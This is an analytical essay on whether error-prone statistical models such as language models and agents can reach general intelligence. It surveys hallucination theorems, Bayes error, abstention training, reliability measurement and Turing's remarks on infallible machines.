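# Can error-prone statistical models reach general intelligence? Errors, reliability and autonomy

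## What the argument says and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a computer system that can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people can do. The leading candidates today are large language models and the software agents that companies build on them. These are statistical models, which means their behaviour comes from fitting billions of numbers to examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. They produce plausible falsehoods (known as hallucinations), misread instructions, and sometimes fail at tasks they have done correctly before. Some critics think these mistakes are inherent in the method and prevent any system built this way from reaching general intelligence.

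Critics put the case in different words, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that learns statistically from data keeps an error rate above zero.
2. When such a system acts alone over many steps, its errors accumulate until it fails.
3. General intelligence, or autonomy in complex environments, needs more reliability than that allows.

Therefore such systems cannot reach general intelligence.

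An error rate "above zero" could be one error in ten or one in ten trillion. The conclusion follows only if the errors in premise 1 are frequent enough, and accumulate fast enough under premise 2, to keep the system below the bar in premise 3. The argument therefore depends on quantities, although it sounds like a point of principle, and most of the dispute is about how large those quantities are.

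### From language model to agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred repetitions of this process.

In the longest stage of training, the developer's software adjusts the model's numbers so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next in a vast body of human writing. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas considers next-word prediction a special task that could yield something like intelligence, because doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Further training then favours answers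 that people prefer or that pass some check.

Nothing in this procedure guarantees that a probable continuation is true, which is the intuition behind premise 1. Each chosen token also becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so an early mistake in an answer can lead to more mistakes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, gave the best-known version of premise 2, a formula in which the chance of an error-free answer shrinks exponentially with the answer's length.

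An agent is a language model placed inside a program that lets it act. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, calls this program a harness. The model's output names a tool, such as a database search or a command that edits a file. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Because each round can change the files or records the next round starts from, mistakes "can propagate and compound", as Anthropic puts it. In this debate, autonomy means going through many such rounds without a person checking each one.

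### Errors, reliability and abstention

The error rate is the share of attempts, steps or answers that are wrong. It is meaningful only when the task, the conditions and what counts as wrong are stated. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. The marking can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a test built on simulated customer service, because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Measured accuracy rose significantly without those tasks, because some of the failures had come from errors in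 the test.

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Engineers used this concept long before language models existed, and Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply it to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They say a reliability claim requires a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. If the operator changes the model, the prompt or the tools, earlier test results may no longer hold.

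Engineers often count reliability in nines. One nine is 90%, two nines is 99%, and three nines is 99.9%, which means one failure in a thousand. An agent that handles a hundred requests a day fails ten times a day at one nine, once a day at two nines, and about once in three years at five nines.

Calculating reliability over many tasks from a success rate per task requires an assumption about how the failures are related. Errors are independent when one error makes another neither more nor less likely. In Anthropic's example of the standard calculation, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds on three attempts in a row with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. This multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, and often they aren't. Pan and colleagues warn against it for systems made of several agents, since copies of the same model tend to fail together.

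A test score, reliability over a period, and the ability to do a task at all are three different things. Suppose an airline tests two refund agents on the same hundred sample cases, giving each agent one attempt at each case, and both get 90 right. Agent A always handles the ninety ordinary cases correctly and always fails the ten that involve two currencies. Agent B has a 90% chance of getting any case right on each attempt, and its errors are independent.

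- On test accuracy they tie, at 90%.
- On ability B wins. Given five tries at each case, B would almost certainly solve all hundred at least once, while A would never solve the ten with two currencies.
- On reliability A wins easily, provided the airline sends it only ordinary cases. It would process fifty of them without a fault. B's chance of doing that is 0.9 multiplied by itself fifty times, about half of one percent.

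An airline would be sensible to let A handle the ordinary refunds unsupervised and to have a clerk watch B, even though B is in one sense more capable.

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure this difference in real systems. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. They scored how repeatable, robust and predictable the agents were, separately from how often they succeeded. Even with deliberate randomness turned off where possible, agents often solved a task on one run and failed it on another. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than the combined reliability score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a more open-ended test of web research and file handling.

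That result supports the critics less than it first appears to, because the score rewards consistency as well as success. An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets the same mark for consistent outcomes as one that succeeds every time, and an agent that reaches the right answer by varying routes loses points. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success, improved noticeably in the recent models, and the newest ones broke rules less often. Still, a rising test score is weak evidence of rising reliability, so citing benchmark records does not address premise 3.

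A system can also abstain when it is unsure, either by declining to answer or act or by handing the case to a person. Pan and colleagues count a well-placed abstention as a success, since a system that stops when it can reason no further has behaved reliably. Abstention complicates premise 1 because a model that answers only the questions it has good grounds for can have a far lower error rate than one that always guesses. But a model that refused everything would make no errors and be useless, so an error rate means little without the share of cases the system declined.

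### What counts as general intelligence

Premise 3 depends heavily on what "general intelligence" means, and people who use the term disagree about its meaning. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

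Most definitions of AGI are based on range of ability. The earliest known use of the term is in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology. According to *Position* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, Gubrud meant systems that rival the brain and could take the place of human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Hanna and Bender (2025), who are critics of the whole idea, quote this definition in *The Myth of AGI*.

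The most detailed attempt to define AGI is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities worth ten points each, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. Avoiding hallucination is included as part of the ability to retrieve memories, but no item covers working dependably through a month of use.

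Other definitions also require reliability. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He was objecting to a definition from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, which requires only better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus argues that this lowers the bar, since nobody would buy a calculator just for being more accurate than the average person. He thinks an AGI should do what people ask of it, recognize what it cannot do, and decline those tasks.

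Some sceptics set a numerical standard for reliability. In one version, an AGI must be at least as reliable as people, so if people do a task correctly 99.999% of the time, the machine must do so at least as often. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis set a softer condition, that an AGI should behave fairly consistently and robustly across all cognitive tasks.

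If the definition of "AGI" includes being at least as reliable as a person, then the claim in premise 3 that AGI needs human-level reliability is true by definition. Whether a statistical model can sustain that reliability is still a factual question, and the answer depends partly on how often people make mistakes in the same work.

If general intelligence is defined to require very high reliability, a machine could prove new theorems and run a laboratory and still not qualify because it got one travel booking in fifty wrong. The critics' conclusion would then be correct, but it would mostly be about the definition.

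If AGI is defined by range alone, premise 3 is a substantive claim that needs an argument. I think the best argument is that the human range includes long jobs that tolerate few errors, such as keeping a company's accounts for a year, so a system that cannot complete them does not cover the range. OpenAI's wording implies some reliability in this way, since it is hard to see how a machine could outperform people at most paid work while failing one task in ten. The second half of premise 3, about autonomy in complex environments, does not depend on how AGI is defined. Whether a firm can leave an agent to run its payroll unsupervised depends on how often the agent fails and how much damage each failure does.

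### "Never" and "not yet"

The argument as numbered above makes the strong claim that statistical models cannot become generally intelligent, whatever their builders do. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) defend a similarly strong claim, that beyond a certain complexity, language models can neither carry out computational and agentic tasks nor verify whether such tasks were done correctly. Landymore's news report on the paper, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, includes the blunter line "There is no way they can be reliable." Sikka and Sikka argue from how much computation a task takes rather than from errors in learning, the basis of premise 1. If they are right, the conclusion could hold even if premise 1 were false.

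The weak claim is that these systems are not yet reliable enough to run unattended. Rabanser and colleagues make this claim about an agent that gets nine tasks in ten right but fails unpredictably on the other one. They argue that such an agent may well be helpful as an assistant but should not run unattended. A programmer who reads every suggestion before accepting it can tolerate one bad suggestion in ten, but when a customer-service agent runs unattended, nobody is there to catch its mistakes.

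Writers often shift between the two claims without saying so. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, replies to *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* article in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the evidence for human-level AI is already clear. Most of the reply's evidence is about current systems, which are brittle, sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and too confident when they have few facts to go on. This supports the weak claim that current systems fall short, which a better model could overturn next year. The reply's subtitle, "Statistical approximation ≠ general intelligence", sounds like the stronger claim that the method can never work. To establish that, a critic has to show that the error rate cannot fall below a certain level and that this level is too high for general intelligence.

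Defenders of statistical models dispute every premise. Against premise 1, they say that training, checking and abstention can reduce error rates as far as a task requires. Against premise 2, they say that an agent that notices and undoes its mistakes need not accumulate them. Against premise 3, they say that people are generally intelligent even though they also make errors, and that engineers have long built dependable machines from undependable parts.

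## Whether a model learned from data must make errors

A learned model can make errors for several unrelated reasons, and premise 1 is much stronger for some than for others. The hardest errors to eliminate occur when the input does not determine the right answer.

### Inputs that do not settle the answer

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, each with one of two diseases, and its records show only symptoms. Of the 600 patients with fever and a cough, 540 have disease A and 60 have disease B. Of the 400 with fever and stomach pain, 100 have A and 300 have B. The records within each group are identical, so the most accurate rule is to name the group's more common disease, A for the patients with a cough and B for those with stomach pain. This rule still gets 60 + 100 = 160 patients wrong, or 16%.

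Statisticians call this 16% the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any rule can reach when the same input can have different correct outputs. For an input x, the best guess is wrong with probability 1 − max P(y | x), where the maximum is taken over the possible answers y. The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all inputs, here 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.16. More records of the same kind would not lower it, because they would only make estimates of the proportions more precise.

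Carlos Gershenson, who studies complex systems at Binghamton University, brought this argument to general readers in *AI's Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate* (2025, reprinted in full by the South African site Stuff). The essay asks whether AI should prescribe drugs. It argues that different illnesses share symptoms, so health data overlap and no AI trained on them can be free of error. Its best evidence comes from education. Gershenson's group tried to predict which students at Mexico's national university would graduate on time, using the records of more than half a million of them. The best algorithms, including one built for the purpose, were right about 80% of the time. Many students had the same grades, age, gender and socioeconomic status, yet only some of them finished on time.

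That is good evidence of overlap, but it doesn't show that the floor is exactly 20%. *The Art of Misclassification* (Franco, Febres and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper that Gershenson co-wrote, proposed a way to estimate the limit on accuracy for a given dataset. In effect, the method looks at the nearest neighbours of each data point and counts how many fall outside the most common class among them. The estimates were often close to the accuracy of the best classifiers. But in a dataset of car evaluations, where six attributes fix the label exactly and a tiny decision tree can learn the rule, the estimated limit was well below the accuracy that ordinary models reached, so an apparent limit estimated from finite data can be an artefact of the method.

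A true Bayes error binds people as well. Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Classification at the Accuracy Limit*, derived the limit from the overlap between categories, and they treat classification as a problem that natural and artificial systems share. A doctor who sees only the clinic's records will also get at least 16% of such patients wrong in the long run. Gershenson grants that people err, and still concludes that human supervision may always be necessary where health is at stake. Bayes error alone does not support that. A supervising doctor can correct an AI that falls short of the best possible rule, but can only beat that rule by bringing in information that the AI lacked. (Gershenson also argues from the unclear legal responsibility for an AI's misdiagnosis, which may be the better reason.)

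Now suppose the clinic adds a blood test that comes out positive for 95% of patients with B and 5% of patients with A, whatever their symptoms. The best rule is then to follow the test, which is wrong for 50 patients in 1,000. The Bayes error has dropped from 16% to 5% without any change to the learning method. The Bayes error depends on both the question and the inputs, so a system that can order a test, search a database or ask the user what they meant can lower it.

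Some inputs do not exist yet when the prediction is due. A student may lose a job or become pregnant after the first year, and Gershenson points out that even an infinite number of student records would not eliminate the errors such events cause. People cannot foresee these events either. The comparison with people in premise 3 depends on whether people have inputs that the machine lacks. They often do. For example, a nurse at the bedside has more information than a model reading the nurse's notes.

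### Facts that appear only once

Other errors occur even though the question has exactly one right answer. Every person has one date of birth, so a question about it has a Bayes error of zero. But no pattern connects names with birthdays, so a model that never saw the date can only guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this with pet photographs. Given millions of labelled photographs, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm can learn to determine a pet's birthday from its photograph.

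*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower bound on how often a model will make up facts of this kind. The bound uses Alan Turing's estimator for the probability of things not yet seen. A birdwatcher who has logged 100 birds, 20 of them from species seen only once, should expect roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a new species. In the same way, if 20% of the statements of some type in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of such statements in fresh text from the same source will be new to the model.

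The proof also needs the model to be calibrated, meaning that the statements it generates with a given probability must, on average, occur that often in real text. This is different from whether the confidence expressed in its answers is accurate. A calibrated model produces unfamiliar statements about as often as real text does, which in this case is 20% of the time. Because the model cannot distinguish the true unfamiliar statements from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly all of that 20% will be false.

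Several assumptions carry the result:

- The facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the training data helps to separate true unseen statements from false ones.
- Plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.
- No unseen statement is much likelier than the rest.

Kalai and Vempala also assume a world that does not change and training text without errors. These idealizations mostly make the model's job easier, so we might expect real models to do worse, though they concede that the messiness of real text could also lower the minimum error rate. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, makes explicit that a "fact" in this framework is anything the source documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This makes the framework a poor test of new ideas, though it is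 reasonable for facts such as birthdays.

The theorem gives no reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. It also doesn't cover facts that the training data repeat. Kalai and Vempala think these include most references to books and articles, since authors and indexes list them in many places. Invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations, but on this analysis they have some other cause, such as a model too small to store everything it read. Kalai and Vempala suggest letting the model consult a database of facts while it writes, even one built entirely from its training data.

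### From generating to judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They did this by comparing producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging test, half the statements are valid, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It counts as accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods.

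Suppose the model wrongly accepts 30% of the falsehoods. Each of them has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least 30% of what the model generates. Suppose it also wrongly rejects valid statements that account for 10% of real text. A calibrated model must then place about 10% of its own output among the low-probability statements. Valid statements can take up only a little of this, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/E, so the rest goes to falsehoods. The model misjudges (30% + 10%) / 2 = 20% of the test and generates falsehoods about 40% of the time. In general, with V valid statements,

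error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

where δ measures the failure of calibration. It is the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's output that lie above the 1/E line. Kalai and colleagues show why δ should be small after the first long stage of training. If the model gave its high-probability statements too much or too little weight overall, simply rescaling them would improve its predictions, and training would already have made that change.

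For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the inequality leads back to facts seen once. Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. Take 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of which concern people whose birthday the data give only once, so that s is 20%. The second term removes about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model therefore gets at least 18% of such questions wrong, provided people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. The authors also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% here, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. With only a million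 statements the third term grows to almost 12 points and the guarantee falls below 8%.

More data may help less than hoped. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows, because a larger collection also includes more obscure people.

Kalai and colleagues' general inequality also covers other sources of error, some of which better engineering can remove. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word in chunks of several letters, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. Later training can also reduce errors copied from false training text. Some questions are too hard to compute, and the proofs about them apply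 to every computable system, whether or not it learned from data.

### Why hallucination is avoidable in principle

The title of the 2023 paper seems to apply to all language models. Vempala, who co-wrote it, says something similar in Georgia Tech's November 2026 article *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". But OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception, since models can abstain.

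The two statements can both be right, because the theorems apply to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. A base model imitates its training text, in which people rarely write that they don't know something. Later training can move a model away from calibration, as it did with GPT-4, and can teach it to abstain. To prove that a system can avoid hallucinating altogether, Kalai and colleagues describe a toy system that combines a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

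The toy system is also useless for almost everything, so although it refutes the claim that errors are unavoidable, it doesn't show that a broad system could avoid them. Kalai and colleagues cite other theorists who found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or fails to cover the full range of valid output. A critic can fairly reply that avoiding errors means giving up the breadth that makes an intelligence general.

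Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame for the remaining hallucinations on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random therefore has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, while one that abstains has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. Developers who tune their models to score well on these benchmarks will therefore favour models that guess when they are unsure.

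Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80% confident has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers, and would do better to abstain. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t.

### What rewarding abstention achieved

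Abstention reduces coverage, the share of questions a system answers, in exchange for higher accuracy on the questions it does answer. In the clinic with no blood test, a system that diagnosed only the coughing patients and referred the rest would cut its error rate from 16% to 10% but leave 40% of patients undiagnosed.

OpenAI published figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini almost always answered, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions and made far fewer errors. But these are different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding abstention. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, ran a cleaner experiment, training the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, under two reward schemes and averaging its results over four sets of factual questions. One scheme treated an abstention like a wrong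 answer, and the other scored it midway between right and wrong. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained another small model, Qwen-3-4B, on medical entrance exam questions with a modest reward for "I don't know".

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong among answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | OpenAI |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | OpenAI |
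| Llama 3.1 8B, abstaining scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% | Wei and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abstaining scored midway | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% | Wei and colleagues |
| Qwen-3-4B, before training, no option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 33% | Jha and colleagues |
| Qwen-3-4B, abstaining rewarded | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 18% | Jha and colleagues |

Wrong answers fell by about two thirds in each pair. The abstentions were also better than random. If Qwen had declined 41% of its questions at random, it would have answered about 40% of the total correctly and 19% incorrectly, instead of 48% and 10%. But it lost almost as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones, and Jha and colleagues tested it on only about 100 questions. All the models were still wrong on 18% to 54% of the questions they chose to answer. No airline or hospital would accept that error rate, although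 two of these models are very small and hard quizzes are a poor measure of routine work.

Better inputs help here, as they did in the clinic. When Wei and colleagues gave Llama retrieved documents, the version trained with the midway score answered 44.4% of questions correctly and 18.8% incorrectly, and left 36.8% unanswered. It answered more questions than it did without the documents and made slightly fewer mistakes.

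The reward is hard to get right. In Jha and colleagues' study, a reward that worked for Qwen led a smaller model to answer "I don't know" every time. *KARL* (2026) traces this kind of failure to the training method, which compares several attempts at the same question. While a model is still weak, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always scores higher. The model can then learn to abstain on everything before it learns which questions it could answer.

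Stating a confidence target works less well than its inventors hoped. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models. With the target at 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% hardly changed the rate. Moon also describes a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

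The models seem to have some of the information they need. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, closely tracked its error rate. But the model acted on that confidence too weakly, with a one-point rise in confidence offsetting only about two thirds of a point in the stated target. Moon tried applying the threshold outside the model, to a corrected estimate of whether each answer was true. At a target of 50%, this beat the "I abstain" instruction when the correction came from the same mix of questions. At a target of 75%, it did worse than the instruction when the correction came from a different question set. A company that relies on abstention would have to test it again whenever the work changes.

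### "Not zero" and "too high"

Premise 1 in its bare form is almost trivially true of language models. Kalai and Vempala observe that a model that gives every string of text a positive probability will hallucinate with positive probability. They add that hallucinations will be rare if this probability is small, which is why the rate needs measuring.

The theorems give some error rates, but each applies to a particular situation. The 18% in the birthday example applies to a calibrated base model working from memory, not to a finished system that looks up the date in a register. The same theory gives no minimum error rate for adding up invoices. Bayes error can be 16% with one set of inputs and 5% with another. So there is no single error rate for "statistical models" that a critic could take from premise 1 and use in premise 3.

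To make that connection for a given job, a critic would need to show how often the best available system still errs when it can use tools, gather further inputs and abstain, and to say how many cases it may hand back. Defenders tend to overlook the critics' valid point that a system which hands back too many cases is not working autonomously. A payroll agent that refers 2% of payslips to a clerk still handles most of the payroll, but one that refers 41%, as Qwen did with its exam questions, is not running the payroll unattended, however few mistakes it makes on the rest. How low the error and referral rates must be depends on the failure rate the job can tolerate, which learning theory does not determine.

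## Whether any general problem solver can be free of error

According to Premise 1, errors come from statistical learning, which suggests that a system built another way could avoid them. The obvious alternative is a program that follows hand-written rules, such as a calculator or tax program. Such a program can be free of error on a narrow task, but it is much less clear that it could remain so across the range of problems that general intelligence implies.

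### Turing on infallible machines

Turing's *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, given to the London Mathematical Society, describes the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer he was designing for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The full text is in *The Essential Turing* (2004), whose editor, Jack Copeland, calls the talk the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

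Turing argued that a machine able to alter its own instructions might come to do things its makers had not foreseen, and that people would then have to regard it as intelligent. He then raised an objection. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable. A machine can search all possible proofs in order of length, and it will eventually find a proof if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and there is no general method for deciding when to stop. A machine built for this task must therefore sometimes fail to answer, whereas a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually.

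People usually associate this objection with Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent and sufficiently expressive formal system leaves some true statements unprovable. Turing did not name Gödel in this passage. He used a closely related result that he and Alonzo Church had proved separately in 1936.

Turing replied that the machine deserved "fair play". Instead of sometimes giving no answer, it could sometimes give a wrong one. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and people readily give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that several theorems show almost exactly this, but that they put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that "makes no pretence at infallibility".

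Turing's claim is narrower than it seems when people quote it alone. He argued that a machine asked about every formula of such a system must sometimes give a wrong answer or none, and that it is unfair to forbid the machine the errors that mathematicians make. It doesn't follow that errors are a sign of intelligence, or that an intelligent machine must make many of them.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) applies the same choice to modern AI. A program that must answer yes or no to every question in a sufficiently expressive language will get some of them wrong. A program that may abstain can avoid these errors, but no program that always finishes can correctly answer every statement of arithmetic that has a proof or a disproof and abstain on the rest. Such a program would mechanically separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, which logicians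 have proved impossible. An error-free program that always finishes must therefore abstain on some questions that have a provable answer.

### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved the best-known theorem of this kind about language models in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They imagine a "formal world" in which a function f gives the only correct output for every possible input. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input. This definition covers any wrong answer, not only plausible inventions.

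Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. If training changes a model, each stage gets its own place in the list.
2. List all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and fill in the answers.
4. Go down the diagonal and choose correct answers that contradict it. The correct answer to s₀ is something other than h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ is something other than h₁'s answer, and so on.

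Every model in the list now gets at least one question wrong. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **yes** | no | no |
| h₁ | no | **no** | yes |
| h₂ | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

In a stronger version of the argument, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. An answer can be any string of text, so the correct answer to s₇ can be chosen to differ from the answers of every model from h₀ to h₇. If the correct answers to later questions are chosen the same way, h₇ is wrong on s₇ and on every question after it.

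Step 1 needs a program that can generate the list. Such a program exists for models whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input, a group that Xu and colleagues say includes all current language models, but not for the set of all programs that always finish. For that set, they apply the argument to one program at a time and show that each has some f on which it fails.

The proof does not involve statistics. Xu and colleagues define an "LLM" as any total computable function, meaning any program that produces an output for every input. A tax program or a rule-based system for medical diagnosis fits that definition as well as GPT-4 does. Training matters only because it changes the program from one stage to the next, and a hand-written program is treated as one that stays the same. The theorem therefore applies to systems built from explicit rules as well as to neural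 networks.

The theorem also establishes less about the real world than the paper's title suggests. It shows that every program fails for some choice of correct answers, f. No computable f defeats every program, because the program that computes f gets everything right. By the paper's definition, a pocket calculator also hallucinates, because 2 + 2 is 5 under some possible f. Xu and colleagues extend their conclusion to real models on the grounds that the formal world is part of the real one, but all that carries over is that no single program can master every computable task.

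They also list problems that are beyond current models. One is writing out every string of n letters in a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 the list has about 1.1 quadrillion entries, so a model whose running time is polynomial in the length of the question cannot finish it. A person couldn't either. The sensible response for both is to decline or to write a short program that would print the list.

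### Infinitely many errors at a negligible rate

The theorem is about which questions a model gets wrong, not how often people ask them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) overlooks this when it concludes from a similar proof of infinitely many errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Suppose one in a million user questions is longer than 10,000 characters, and a system gets all of those wrong and all shorter ones right. It fails on infinitely many possible questions, but its error rate is 0.0001%.

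The same is true of the table. The proof guarantees that model number one billion is wrong from question one billion onwards. If users rarely ask anything that far down the list, the guaranteed errors rarely happen.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal result and prove a compatible theorem. Given enough good training data and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that language models' failures in practice come from the data or the algorithm, and that diagonal arguments cannot explain them.

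Their theorem also offers little practical guarantee. It assumes nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another, so it cannot rely on a model's ability to generalize. In effect, the training data would have to include most of the questions users are likely to ask. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space. People would ask only a minute fraction of these, but that is probably still far more than any developer could collect answers for. Real models do better than the theorem implies because real questions have patterns.

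*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) makes several further objections to the diagonal argument, though it still considers hallucination inevitable for other reasons. Real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are only finitely many of them and no model can make infinitely many errors. People cannot solve the uncomputable problems either. A model could also avoid many wrong answers by answering "I don't know".

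Xu and colleagues concede that their theorem does not account for errors on problems within a model's computing power and offers little insight into probabilities. They also accept that it does not apply to a model that consults a database or other tools. In their proof, they take the model's answers as given and then choose correct answers that contradict them, which is impossible if the model can look up the correct answers.

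Yet they also call it a "direct corollary" that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails or human control. This does not follow, because a rule-based controller for a car's brakes is also a computable function, and the same reasoning would apply to it too. Whether anyone should rely on either system depends on how often it fails at braking, which the theorem has no bearing on.

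### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

An AI system can still avoid every error if it may abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, investigated what it would lose by doing so. They use three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may reply "don't know" as often as it likes.
- A group of people *trust* a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
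- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. Their main example is checking whether programs terminate. Let A be a system that takes a program as input and outputs "terminates", "does not terminate" or "don't know". For simplicity, assume that A always finishes and always gives the same output for the same program. We can then write a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs "terminates", G loops forever. Otherwise, G stops at once.

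If A outputs "terminates", G runs forever and A is wrong. If A outputs "does not terminate", G stops and A is wrong again. An accurate A must therefore output "don't know", and then G stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G terminates, but A can never output that answer. By the definition above, A lacks human-level reasoning. Retraining A to handle G would not help, because the retrained system would have its own G.

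The problem also arises for tasks with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program that does not halt within T steps, and a person who trusts A can prove this in a few lines. A has to run for almost T steps before it can give the answer, so if T is a trillion, the person does far less work than A. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to planning, searching large networks, and checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

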